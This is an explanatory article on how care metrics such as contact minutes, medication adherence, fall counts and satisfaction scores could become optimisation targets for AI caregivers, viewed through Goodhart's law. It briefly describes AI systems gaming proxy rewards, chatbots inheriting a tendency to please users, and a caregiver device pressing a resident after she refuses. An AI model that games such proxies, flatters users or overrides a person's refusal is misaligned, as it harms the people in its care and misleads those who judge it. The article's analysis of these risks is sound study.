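# Care minutes, medication rates, fall counts and satisfaction scores as targets for AI caregivers

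## What do these care metrics count, and what is Goodhart's law?

Home care is help with daily living from a paid worker in a person's own home. Residential care is similar help, usually more of it, in a place where the person lives alongside others. Councils, insurers and inspectors judge both largely by four kinds of measure: the minutes of care delivered, the share of prescribed medicine taken, the falls recorded and the satisfaction reported. Developers now offer AI caregivers, which are software and robots that remind, monitor, talk with or physically help dependent people, or schedule help for them. These measures are the obvious ones to train and judge AI caregivers on. Since the 1970s, social scientists and economists have warned about what happens to a measure when people use it as a target, a warning usually called Goodhart's law.

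An invented but ordinary visit shows where the numbers come from. A woman of 84 lives alone, and her council pays for half an hour of help every morning. The care worker arrives at 8.02 and scans a tag by the front door with her phone. She helps the woman wash and dress, makes porridge, watches her take two tablets, ticks off the tasks in an app, writes "no concerns" and scans the tag again at 8.27. The visit is recorded as 25 minutes of contact, one day's medicine taken and zero falls. The satisfaction score comes months later, when the woman's daughter, who visits on Sundays, helps her tick "very satisfied" on a postal questionnaire.

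### Contact minutes

A contact minute is a minute that a record shows the care worker spent with the person. It is the natural unit of time-and-task care, in which a council buys home care as a list of tasks for the worker to do in a visit of fixed length.

The record usually comes from electronic call monitoring, which logs when a care worker arrives and leaves. The worker scans a tag in the client's home, calls a free number from the landline there, or uses a phone app that records its location. Software then compares the times with the rota, raises an alert if nobody has logged in, and can add the length of the visit directly to the invoice.

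In the United States the same technique is called electronic visit verification, and federal law requires it for Medicaid, the public programme that pays for health and social care for people on low incomes. According to the government's Medicaid page *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)*, states had to require it for personal care by January 2020 and for home health care by January 2023. A state that fails to do so can lose up to 1% of the federal contribution to its costs. Mostly Medicaid's *Medicaid Concepts* lists six things the system must record: the date, the place, the type of service, the worker, the recipient, and the start and end times. All six bear on whether a visit happened, which fits the law's purpose. *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services*, from MACPAC, a commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, describes that purpose as checking that scheduled visits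 took place, to leave less room for fraud, and adds that the same data can help to find gaps in care.

England ties payment more directly to the log. Townson (2026), in *Homecare*, a paper for the trade association of homecare providers, reports that many councils and NHS bodies pay only for recorded contact time. Oldham Council's tender for 2026/27 offers £25.00 an hour for the exact minutes logged, so the half-hour visit described above would earn the provider 25 minutes' pay. The association has an interest in higher fees, but these are contract terms rather than its opinion.

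In Australia, "care minutes" measure average staff time per resident across a residential home, rather than logged visits to each resident. Homes work towards a sector-wide average of 215 minutes per resident per day, including 44 from a registered nurse, and the government adjusts this target to the needs of each home's residents. A home calculates its figure by dividing the time its nurses and care workers worked by the total number of days its residents spent there, and the result counts towards its public star rating. Because the figure is an average, a home could report 215 minutes while one resident received 400 and another 90.

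### The adherence rate

The adherence rate (some sources say compliance rate) is the share of prescribed medicine that a record shows as supplied or taken. It matters a good deal which of the two it is. In home care the worker signs a chart for each dose, and the rate is the number of doses signed for divided by the number due. Insurers stand further off and work from pharmacy claims, with a measure called the proportion of days covered:

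proportion of days covered = days on which the person had the medicine in hand, going by pharmacy records ÷ days in the period

Each claim gives the date the person collected the medicine and how many days it should last. The analyst adds up the days covered by these supplies, counting an early refill from the day the previous supply runs out so that no day counts twice. Nobody observes whether the person takes the medicine. By convention, a person counts as adherent if at least 80% of days are covered, which is 292 days in a 365-day year. Someone who collects ten 30-day supplies in the year has 300 days covered, or 82%, and counts as adherent, while someone who collects nine has 270 days, or 74%, and does not.

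Medicare, the US federal health insurance for older people, uses the 80% line in its star ratings of drug plans, for certain medicines against diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol. A plan's score is the share of its members who reach the line, and private Medicare plans with high overall ratings earn bonus payments. A member who goes from 79% to 80% raises the plan's score, while one who goes from 30% to 75% does not, though that change may matter a great deal to her health. The threshold of 80%, or 292 days a year, is convenient for counting, but no drug suddenly starts working at that point.

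### Falls

Falls are commonly counted in two ways, and one measure can improve while the other worsens. One is the fall rate, which divides the number of falls by the time people were at risk of falling. A home with 40 residents accumulates 1,200 resident-days in a 30-day month, so if staff record six falls, the rate is 5 per 1,000 resident-days. Every recorded fall counts, including a harmless slide off the edge of a bed. In home care, the worker may not see a fall and must rely on what the person tells her the next morning, so some falls are never recorded.

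The other measure is the percentage of residents who had at least one fall with major injury, such as a fracture or a serious head injury. It counts residents rather than falls, so a resident who breaks a hip in her only fall is included, while one who falls ten times and only bruises herself is not. A home that encourages frail people to walk might have a high fall rate and a low injury percentage or, with worse luck, a high figure for both.

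The US federal government uses the injury measure in its public five-star ratings of nursing homes and in a programme that adjusts their payment by performance. Until now the measure has been based on the Minimum Data Set, a standard assessment that each home's own staff fill in. The trade outlet Skilled Nursing News reported that from 1 January 2027 the government will also search claims and other records from hospital stays and emergency visits for injuries. Jessie McGill, a specialist at an association for nursing-home nurses, told the outlet that homes could see their figures worsen without any actual increase in falls or injuries, since they have little control over how a hospital codes a diagnosis. She may be right, but a rise could equally mean that the hospital records contain injuries the homes' assessments had missed, and no one will be able to tell which from the percentage alone.

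### Satisfaction

A satisfaction score is either the average rating people give a service or the share who choose the most favourable answers. English councils send a yearly questionnaire to a sample of the people whose long-term support they arrange, and the headline figure is the share who are "extremely" or "very" satisfied. In the United States, Medicare requires home health agencies to have an outside firm survey their patients. The survey includes a rating of the agency from 0 to 10.

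The American survey affects income through the payment scheme that Townson describes, which can raise or lower an agency's Medicare payments by up to 5%, depending on a composite of patients' outcomes, their use of other health services and their reported experience. The survey is only one part of that composite, so it has much less influence on payment than Oldham's log of minutes, which decides the whole amount.

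The satisfaction score is the only one of the four metrics that comes from asking somebody what the care was like. People with advanced dementia often cannot complete a questionnaire, and many others need help with one, so a relative helps or answers for them, and all the answers go into the same total. The daughter in the example has never been in the house at eight on a weekday morning. Her "very satisfied" may reflect a clean kitchen, a mother who seems cheerful on Sundays, or relief that somebody comes at all.

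### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as something of a joke in central banking. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, told the story in an account that a central-banking blog later reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks could not control inflation directly, so they set targets for the quantity of money. Each country chose the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with incomes and prices. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property crash might have explained some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

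Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney, which the Reserve Bank of Australia's bibliography dates to July 1975, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is placed on it "for control purposes". Calling this a law overstates his claim. He later described it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and said he was somewhat surprised that people took it seriously.

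The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point slightly earlier than Goodhart. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes the two discoveries as independent, with Campbell's first. Campbell presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974. He argued that the more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Others came to call this Campbell's law. In one of his cases, a scheme in Texarkana paid private contractors according to how far pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. In another, an employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, so the staff concentrated on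 the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also thought that tests might be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came two decades later, from other writers. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities, reworded this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everybody expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any particular student.

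These claims differ, as contact minutes show. Suppose that longer visits used to go with better care because attentive workers stayed longer. Goodhart's claim is about that correlation. Once a council pays by the minute, minutes stop predicting good care as they used to, and this could happen without anybody lying. Campbell's claim is about people and institutions. Workers or managers come under pressure to adjust the log and change the visits to suit it, so the care gets worse as well as the data. Strathern's degree example adds a case in which every record may be honest. If nearly every provider reports that nearly every visit ran to length, the figure no longer separates good providers from poor ones. Strathern's wording is also the bluntest, because Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more" allow for a little pressure to do only a little damage, whereas Strathern says the measure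 stops being good.

People often confuse these laws. The blogger alexwlchan, in *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, agrees that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell, but then attributes Strathern's sentence to Goodhart. *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry by the open research network FORRT, is further off, defining the law as the observation that "measuring something inherently changes user behaviour". The three original statements are only about what happens when somebody uses a measure to control or decide something. Nothing in them suggests that a care worker makes a fall record less reliable by writing it so that her colleague will know about the fall in the afternoon.

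### Goal, proxy, reward and optimisation pressure

The goal of care is the person's wellbeing, dignity and a life lived as they want. This can't be measured directly, so anyone who wants to compare providers, or decide what to pay them, uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. All four care metrics are proxies. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a medical case in which the difference between a proxy and what it stood for went unnoticed at first. Researchers searched patients' records for predictors of stroke, and among the best they found were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records captured strokes only through billing codes for people who had gone to a doctor, had the tests and received the diagnosis, so the model had largely learned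 to pick out people who use a lot of health care. Similarly, a fall count includes only the falls that somebody wrote down.

For an AI system, reward means the number that its developers train or select it to increase. (It can also mean the payment a care provider earns, and the text specifies when it does.) Training makes many small adjustments to the system's internal settings, each of which slightly improves some score. Thomas and Uminsky point out that in this kind of training a measure is the target by definition, and they infer that AI heightens the risks Goodhart described. The first point is hard to dispute, but the inference is less certain, because the damage in a given case depends on how good the measure was to begin with and how strongly the system optimizes it.

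That last quantity, optimisation pressure, is how hard and how widely a system searches for a higher score. A manager who checks the month's contact minutes and speaks to two slow workers applies a little. A scheduling program that compares a hundred thousand possible rotas every night and keeps the highest-scoring one applies much more, even if both use the same number. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal. They hold that the importance of all four depends on the amount of optimisation pressure, so they consider the problem especially critical for AI.

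## What is good care, and how closely do the metrics follow it?

Judging whether a metric follows good care requires an idea of good care that does not come from the metric. The people who receive care have the best claim to say what good care is, and researchers have asked some of them.

### What people who receive care value

Hughes and Burch (2019), in *‘I'm not just a number on a sheet, I’m a person’*, studied 17 people aged 67 to 92 who received home care in the east of England. They asked participants to describe in an interview their lives and how they had come to need care, keep a diary about their carers for two weeks, and discuss the entries in a second interview. Only eight completed all three stages. The title quotes Lionel (a pseudonym), whose carers did not ring when they were going to be late. He had worked in sales and always rang a customer when he could not keep a promise.

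Timing mattered because the rest of the day depended on it. Clare once missed her day centre because the carer came so early that she would have had to sit in her wheelchair for hours. Susan, who was afraid of falling, waited on the toilet after a carer left her there without saying when anyone would return. She also said that carers rushed her when they were running late.

Eleven of the 17 stressed how much it mattered to have the same carers. New carers hurt Maurice by rubbing his legs in the wrong direction. Susan did not want to shower with a stranger in the house, and wrote in her diary that her regular carer stayed no longer than the others, got everything done and still had time for a chat. Her good and bad visits would look the same in a record of contact minutes. The underlying log also shows who the worker was and when she arrived, so an agency could work out how often visits ran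 late and how many different people each client had to let in, but this information is lost when the minutes are added up.

Several participants also wanted company. Clare had no complaint about her care, only about "sitting here alone for so long". Others found carers intrusive, including Susan, who was fond of her regular ones, so more visiting is not better for everybody. The sample may exaggerate the importance of punctuality, because 14 of the 17 participants came from day centres and had transport to catch. It also left out anyone who lacked the mental capacity to understand the research.

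In *Taking time*, Ward, Rummery and colleagues (2022) worked with 67 people with dementia and 60 of their relatives and other supporters in England, Scotland and Sweden, mostly by interviewing them on walks around their neighbourhoods and mapping who they knew. The researchers concluded that people lost control over their own time when they accepted formal care, and could do little to change the terms of that care.

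When people's dementia is too advanced for an interview, relatives usually speak for them. In *Home care in dementia*, Dalgarno, Gillan and colleagues (2021) analysed written answers from 52 family carers recruited through a charity's website. The relatives asked for much the same things: familiar carers, and enough time for them to get to know the person. One described a carer who sang old army songs with her client while she did the chores. These relatives chose to take part, and a daughter may value reassurance that her father would not have asked for.

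Dustin Prestridge, a care worker, wrote in the American magazine Generations about a client whose every visit and task was on file. The man was one of the loneliest people Prestridge had ever known, "but nothing in his chart would have shown that". This is only one anecdote, but it shows that a complete care record can miss a client's loneliness.

### Three accounts of the goal

Philosophers and psychologists have tried to say what ties such wishes together. Tom Kitwood, an English psychologist who wrote about dementia in the 1990s, based his account on personhood, the standing that people give one another through recognition, respect and trust. On this view, a person with dementia can keep that standing if others continue to grant it, and carers can erode it without meaning any harm. One of his examples, which Ward and colleagues take up, is "outpacing", giving care faster than the person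 can follow. If a confused woman needs fifteen minutes to understand what is happening as she is washed, and a worker finishes in eight, the worker has harmed her even though she is clean.

The American political theorist Joan Tronto, in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), described care as a process in which somebody notices a need, somebody takes responsibility for it, somebody does the work, and the person cared for responds. The response is part of the care because it is the only way the carer learns whether the help met the need. A ticked task list shows that the work was done, but not how the person responded.

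The capability approach, which began with the economist Amartya Sen, judges a life by what the person is able to do and be, including options she doesn't use. A woman who could go to the day centre but prefers to stay at home is better off than one who misses it because her carer is late, even though both spend the day at home.

The three accounts differ when safety conflicts with what the person wants. Suppose a woman who fell last month wants to keep walking alone to the bench in her garden. On a capabilities account, losing the walk is a real loss, to be weighed against the chance of a broken hip, which could end all her walks. Kitwood's account focuses more on how the carer treats her. Hiding her shoes would wrong her even if it prevented a fall, but telling her honestly that she can't go alone, and offering an arm, might not. Tronto holds the carer responsible for the woman's safety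 but also warns that carers easily come to think they know people's needs better than the people themselves do. She gives no rule for ranking that responsibility against that warning. None of these accounts settles the case, but all of them treat a fall as one bad thing among others. A carer who kept the woman in her chair all day could report no falls that month and still fail her on all three accounts.

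### Measuring quality of life

The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) is the best-known English attempt to measure the goal directly. Its questionnaires and other instruments measure "social care-related quality of life", the parts of a person's life that care services can affect. They cover eight domains: control over daily life, personal cleanliness and comfort, food and drink, personal safety, social participation, occupation, accommodation, and dignity. *Use of the adult social care outcomes toolkit (ASCOT) in research studies* traces the toolkit's approach to Sen.

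Each domain has four possible answers. In the version printed in *A mixed-methods study evaluating the impact of an excursion-based social group*, the answers on social life range from "as much social contact as I want with people I like" to feeling socially isolated. The dignity item is about the care itself, and covers how being helped affects a person's sense of her own significance. Safety means feeling safe, including being free from the fear of falling. Someone who has not fallen for a year because she is too afraid to stand up would score badly on safety despite having a fall count of zero.

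The researchers who built ASCOT weighted the answers by the preferences of the English public and put the weighted total on a common scale:

quality of life score = (0.203 × weighted total) − 0.466

A score of 1 is the ideal state in all eight domains. A score of 0 is a state the public judged no better than being dead, and the lowest possible score is −0.17. Combining the domains into one score implies that a good enough diet can make up for some loss of control, which Kitwood might well have disputed.

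ICECAP-O, a shorter questionnaire for older people, follows the capability approach more closely and is not specific to care. *Construct validity of measures of care home resident quality of life* (Allan, Rand and colleagues, 2025) lists its five items as attachment, security, role, enjoyment and control. The respondent says how much of each the person is able to have, from none to all, and the total score runs from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability).

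Many care home residents cannot fill in either questionnaire. A pilot in English homes, *Assessing the feasibility of measuring residents’ quality of life in English care homes*, found that researchers could not consistently collect the data from residents alone. In *A cross-sectional study exploring the relationship between regulator quality ratings and care*, Towers, Palmer and colleagues (2019) instead used a version of ASCOT in which a researcher observes the resident, talks to her as far as she is able, interviews staff and any available family, and then rates each domain. Two researchers who rated the same 50 residents agreed closely (a coefficient of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the method takes days in every home.

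It is cheaper to ask a member of staff. In the study by Allan and colleagues, staff answered ASCOT as they thought the resident would have, but a third of the scores were still missing. Staff may also overlook harms they contribute to. *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia*, a systematic review, describes a study in which relatives gave clearly lower ratings to residents who were physically restrained than to those who were not. The difference in staff ratings was much smaller and could have been due to chance. However, the estimates were too imprecise to show that staff and relatives really differed.

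### How closely do the official figures match?

Few studies have compared official figures for care with residents' measured quality of life, and most of those concern inspectors' ratings of residential care. In England, the national regulator, the Care Quality Commission, rates every home as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. Towers and colleagues scored the quality of life of 293 residents in 34 homes in the south-east. The average score was 0.79 in good and outstanding homes and 0.71 in homes that required improvement. After adjusting for differences between residents, such as dementia and how much people could do for themselves, they found a gap of 0.073, or 9.5% of the average score (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 15.8%).

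So the rating does contain information about residents' lives, but a family can infer little from it about any one resident. Quality-of-life scores ranged from roughly 0.3 to 1.0 in both groups of homes. Only about 14% of the variation in scores was between homes, and the rest was between residents of the same home. Even a perfect rating of homes therefore could not have correlated with individual residents' scores at more than about 0.37, the square root of 0.14. In homes of every rating, residents had more unmet needs in control, occupation and social life than in cleanliness, food and safety, although the public gives the first three the most weight.

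Allan and colleagues found a less consistent relationship among 679 residents of 34 homes. Outstanding homes scored 0.113 higher on ASCOT than homes that required improvement. Good homes, where almost three-quarters of the residents lived, scored 0.023 lower than homes that required improvement, a difference that could easily be chance. That estimate is imprecise enough that a gap as large as the one Towers and colleagues found is still just possible. On ICECAP-O, no rating made a statistically significant difference. The researchers had predicted this because ICECAP-O covers life in general rather than care. But the estimate for outstanding homes was larger than on ASCOT (0.134), though less certain, so the result doesn't show that inspectors' ratings are unrelated to capability.

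The largest comparison, *Measuring Nursing Home Quality of Life* (2023), covered more than 25,000 long-stay residents in Minnesota and Ohio, two states that survey residents directly. It compared their answers with three kinds of official data: the items on personal preferences in the Minimum Data Set, its questionnaire on depression, and the number of times inspectors had cited the home for failings related to quality of life. The correlations ranged from 0.003 to 0.3. Together with residents' demographics and ability to function, these measures explained less than 21% of the variation in quality of life.

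Inconsistent answers from residents can explain only part of the weak correlations. Ng, Shippee and colleagues (2021), in *Quality-of-Life Scores for Nursing Home Residents Are Stable Over Time*, checked about 9,000 Minnesota residents who took the survey two years in a row and found a coefficient of about 0.6 between the years, where 1 would mean no change in anyone's position. If all the change were noise, an observed correlation of 0.3, the strongest of the correlations, would correspond to a true one of about 0.39, which is still modest.

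Unlike the other metrics, satisfaction can overlap with quality of life by design. Kwon and Bowblis (2026), in *Associations between nursing home leadership turnover and resident satisfaction*, note that Ohio's satisfaction survey and Minnesota's quality-of-life survey share some questions word for word, such as "Do you like the food here?" They also warn that residents may be satisfied because they expect little, and can be content with the service but still lonely. A questionnaire with questions about whether people enjoy how they spend their time is a much better proxy than a single box marked "very satisfied". Even the Ohio survey separates homes only slightly on some comparisons. Kwon and Qiu (2023), in *What Do Nursing Homes Receiving High Complaints Got to Do With Residents’ Quality of Life?*, found that homes with many official complaints two years in a row scored 1.48 points lower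 out of 100.

There is even less evidence for the other three metrics. None of these studies compared contact minutes, adherence rates or fall counts with residents' quality of life. Towers and colleagues tried to include staffing ratios, the nearest equivalent to Australia's care minutes, but too many homes had missing figures. Often there is no quality-of-life data to compare a metric with. In a survey of care home staff described in *Public Involvement to Enhance Care Home Research*, fewer than a third of respondents recorded any information about quality of life.

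Satisfaction is therefore probably the closest of the four to the goal, at least where the survey asks about daily life and the person can answer for herself. Minutes are necessary up to a point, since nobody can give unhurried care in a ten-minute visit, but beyond that Susan's diary suggests that who comes matters more. Medicines and falls affect health, which is part of wellbeing, but have little to do with being known, having company or deciding when to get up. Goodhart's central banks at least chose measures that had moved with incomes and prices in the past. A council that pays for care by these numbers is relying on proxies that are weak or untested even before anyone has a reason to game them.

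## Where do AI systems in care meet these metrics?

A weak proxy does little harm if nobody acts on it. A care metric can affect an AI caregiver through its training, its developers' tests, the contract that pays for it or the instructions it receives. How much this matters also depends on what the machines can do, and in most homes their abilities are still fairly modest.

### AI caregivers in use in late 2026

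An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, describes a robot that helps Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia and a brain injury, in a flat in Durham, New Hampshire. The robot, a Stretch 4, is a wheeled pole with a telescoping gripper and sells for nearly $30,000. Several times a day it rolls out and prompts him to eat lunch, drink water or exercise, and if he agrees to exercise, it plays a workout video. It also reminds him about his medicines, and to wash once he has gone into the bathroom. His wife, who uses a wheelchair, says she can now leave him at home while she buys groceries or plays mahjong. This is a real benefit, but to one household, in a trial that a University of New Hampshire laboratory runs with federal research money.

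Companion devices are simpler. ElliQ is a swivelling tabletop machine that talks to older people but cannot fetch anything. New York State's Office for the Aging announced in 2022 that it would give the devices to more than 800 people. At a day centre in San Jose, a four-foot robot called Mirokai plays music and runs trivia games for clients with mild to moderate dementia. It can cost up to $80,000, according to CBS News' *Bay Area adult day care center uses AI-powered robot to entertain clients*. Telephone agents need only a phone in the home. Local governments in South Korea use one called CareCall, from the internet company Naver, to ring older people who live alone and ask about their meals, sleep and health.

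Other systems mainly help staff. Hoskins and van Ark (2025), in *Productivity and Responsible AI in Adult Social Care*, describe a camera system that detects a fall and alerts staff, who watch the footage before deciding whether to call an ambulance. They also discuss software that assigns care workers to visits, and warn that it could prioritise short journeys over familiar carers, so that a client meets a different carer every day. Their example is hypothetical, but most of the people Hughes and Burch interviewed did not want this.

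Families can create new metrics. *Technology & the Dynamics of Care for Older People* (Fetterolf, Elder and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical 80-year-old man with dementia, Isaiah, who plays music through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. His son lives in another state and checks an app to see how often Isaiah has spoken to it. The son finds a high number reassuring, though a lonely man might well talk to Alexa more than a contented man would. Isaiah doesn't understand that anyone is checking.

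Much of the writing on AI caregivers describes things that no system yet does routinely. *Redefining Elderly Care with Agentic AI* (Khalil, Ahmad and Ali, 2025) reviews proposals for language models that would monitor a person's health, adjust reminders and coordinate care without waiting for instructions. One of its few commercial examples is an assistant from AlayaCare, a home-care software company, that uses data such as illnesses and earlier falls to identify clients at risk of hospital admission. The fall record is an input here rather than a target, and an unrecorded fall could make a client look safer than she is.

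It is hard to say how many people these systems reach. CBS News repeats a forecast that the market for elder-care robots will grow from $3.4 billion in 2025 to nearly $10 billion by 2033, but a sales forecast is a poor guide to present use. Hoskins and van Ark report that only around 10% of Japanese care homes had any AI or robotic application in 2023, although Japan had prioritized such technology for years, and that most uses in English social care were still at the pilot stage. They also cite a 2021 review of AI in nursing care in which 83% of the studies relied on data from laboratory conditions. The technology has improved a great deal since, so that figure reflects the thin early evidence more than what current systems can do.

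### Training rewards and tests

A company that sells a device to remind people to take their tablets could repeatedly adjust the device's program to raise the adherence rate, which makes adherence the training reward. It could instead train the program on something else, test ten versions and release the one with the highest adherence. An insurer could pay the company for every customer who reaches 80% adherence. Or the company could instruct the device to make sure people take their tablets.

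All four push towards the same number, but some push harder than others. Training can search an enormous range of behaviour, including some that nobody at the company would have thought of. Choosing the best of ten versions applies much less optimisation pressure, although repeating the choice every month for years would add up. Payment acts on the company first. Its managers may respond by changing the training, tests or instructions, or by recruiting easier customers. An instruction can be the weakest or the strongest of the four, depending on how capable the system is and what else its developers have told it to respect.

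No developer is publicly known to have trained a deployed AI caregiver directly on contact minutes, adherence, falls or satisfaction. This is weak evidence that no such system exists, because companies seldom publish what they train on. The nearest published example is REINFORCE, an American clinical trial in which a learning algorithm chose daily text messages for people with type 2 diabetes. Electronic pill bottles recorded when patients opened them, and the algorithm's reward depended on the adherence these records showed. The patients managed their own medicines, so the algorithm was not an AI caregiver in the sense used here, but the method would transfer easily to one.

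Satisfaction could also enter training indirectly. A companion device built on a general-purpose chatbot may inherit a tendency to please users, because developers such as OpenAI have trained chatbots partly on users' ratings.

Published tests of language models for elderly care can be far removed from care itself. Khalil and colleagues cite a project that adapted models to elderly-care tasks and reported a precision of 86.78% and an F1 score of 86.21%. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, and F1 combines it with the share of correct answers the model found. Choosing between versions on these scores would give a developer a more accurate model, which is useful, but the scores would not measure whether people took their tablets or minded being asked.

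### Payment under the ACCESS model

Medicare has gone furthest in paying for the results of technology-supported care. CMS (2025), the federal agency that runs Medicare, announced the ACCESS model as a voluntary ten-year test with a start date of 5 July 2026. Participating providers receive regular payments for managing patients' long-term conditions, and earn the full amount only if enough patients reach measurable health goals. Healthcare Innovation's *CMS to Test ‘Outcome-Aligned Payments’ for Tech-Supported Care* (2025) lists heart, kidney, metabolic, musculoskeletal and behavioural conditions as covered. Providers may use methods such as virtual consultations, medication management and authorised devices.

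ACCESS pays for meeting clinical goals, not directly for any of the four care metrics. National Law Review gives lower blood pressure and reduced pain as examples of these goals. An AI system that reminded a patient to take her blood-pressure tablets would therefore help the provider earn the full payment only if her blood pressure came down. This is better than paying for each dose, because the provider could then be paid for tablets the patient threw away.

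The payment rule still has a threshold. For 2026–27, a provider receives full payment only if at least 50% of its patients meet all their required targets, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *CMS ACCESS Model Update*. A provider with 200 patients therefore needs 100 patients to meet their targets. With only 99, it has the same reason to concentrate on patients who have nearly reached their targets as a drug plan facing the 80% adherence threshold.

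Medicare also reduces the payment if patients get too many defined substitute services from other Medicare providers. This discourages providers from collecting the fee while others do the work, but it could also give them a reason to keep patients from seeking help elsewhere. It is too early to measure either effect, because each care period lasts 12 months and the first could not end before July 2027.

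ACCESS is a scheme for managing chronic illness, and much of home care falls outside it. It does not reward providers when a client has company or can choose when to get up. It matters here because an American company that supplies an AI health assistant may now have customers whose income depends on a score, whatever the developer trained the assistant to do.

### Instructions and targets

The robot in New Hampshire follows a written care protocol, posted on the couple's wall, that covers exercise, meals, medicines and the evening routine. A machine that only has to remind Brian Marquis to take his tablets is done after the reminder, whereas one that has to make sure he takes them isn't done until he swallows them, so it has a reason to ask again if he says no.

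*Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, September 2026), a paper on how to specify safe AI systems, describes an elderly-care system with three explicit goals of the more demanding kind: safe mobility, medication compliance and timely emergency response. Engineers working on the system must also ask how it might succeed at its task but fail ethically or safely. The system has a ladder of eight responses.

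| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Watch passively and log |
| 1 | Give an unobtrusive spoken prompt |
| 2 | Give a reminder timed to suit the situation |
| 3 | Repeat the reminder and require an acknowledgement |
| 4 | Notify a human caregiver |
| 5 | Run an automatic safety check or take a precaution |
| 6 | Ask a caregiver to intervene |
| 7 | Call the emergency services or a similar emergency contact |

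The system moves up the ladder partly when something unexpected happens and partly according to a "regret" index, which estimates the risk that it has chosen a worse action than it could have. The index uses the person's reactions to prompts:

regret index = persistence × sensitivity ÷ trust, up to a maximum of 1

persistence = 0.1 × e^(0.15 × number of recent prompts)

sensitivity = (0.5 × response time ÷ expected time) + (0.3 × refusal rate) + (0.2 × abandonment rate)

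Trust starts at 1 and falls as the system takes actions that score badly. In the paper's example, a resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a medicine prompt instead of the expected 5, refuses 20% of prompts and abandons 10%. Her sensitivity is 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with trust at 0.8, the index is about 0.27, and the system carries on as usual. After five, with trust at 0.6, the index is about 0.56, just below its standard limit of 0.6. A sixth would raise the index to about 0.65 even if trust fell no further, and the system would move to level 5 or 6.

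This is a serious attempt to stop a machine from nagging, because pestering the resident counts against it even if she eventually takes the tablet. But the index cannot distinguish a woman who has collapsed from one who has heard the prompts and doesn't want the tablet, since both leave prompts unanswered. A high score leads to a check, a caregiver or an emergency call. The system never accepts a resident's refusal and leaves her alone on the upper part of the ladder, though a human caregiver who arrives at level 6 might.

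Almohammadi and colleagues tested the design in simulation, without residents. When they froze the simulated sensors, a version that relied on sensors alone failed silently in 96% of runs, and the full version in none. The full version also detected risk after an average of 4.1 time steps, compared with 72 for the sensor-only version. These results show that the rules work as intended under simulated resistance and surprises, which is a useful first check but not evidence of safer care. They also compared limits for the index and found that 0.8 was unsafe while 0.7 or lower worked. This is a published example of using a test score to choose between versions, although the score measured simulated failures rather than actual falls.

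### Software that sets the amount of care

Software can also determine how much care a person gets. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm to set the weekly hours of home care that disabled and older people received through Medicaid. The algorithm sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment, and each group had a fixed number of hours. The journalist Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her hours cut from 56 to 32 a week, though her condition had not improved.

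Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people who had lost hours. The litigation revealed errors in the software, which failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm, because the state had not given the public adequate notice of the change. The ruling was procedural and did not decide how many hours anyone needed. The algorithm cut people's care by applying a fixed formula that contained some errors, and it did not learn or optimize for a reward. The staff who visited these people had no authority to restore the hours.

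naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, uses a program called nH Predict to project how many days of nursing-home care a patient will need after a hospital stay. The program compares the patient with a database of about six million others. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In a lawsuit, his estate and other families allege that the company used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its own insurance terms, which said that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions.

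UnitedHealth denies this. *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, told the trade outlet Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

The target set for staff is the part of this story closest to Goodhart's law. STAT reported, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, that internal documents set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. That left almost no room for clinical judgement if managers applied the goal to each patient, though it left more if they applied it to an average over many patients. Either way, a forecast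 that staff must match will look accurate even if it was wrong, because they will have timed discharges to fit it.

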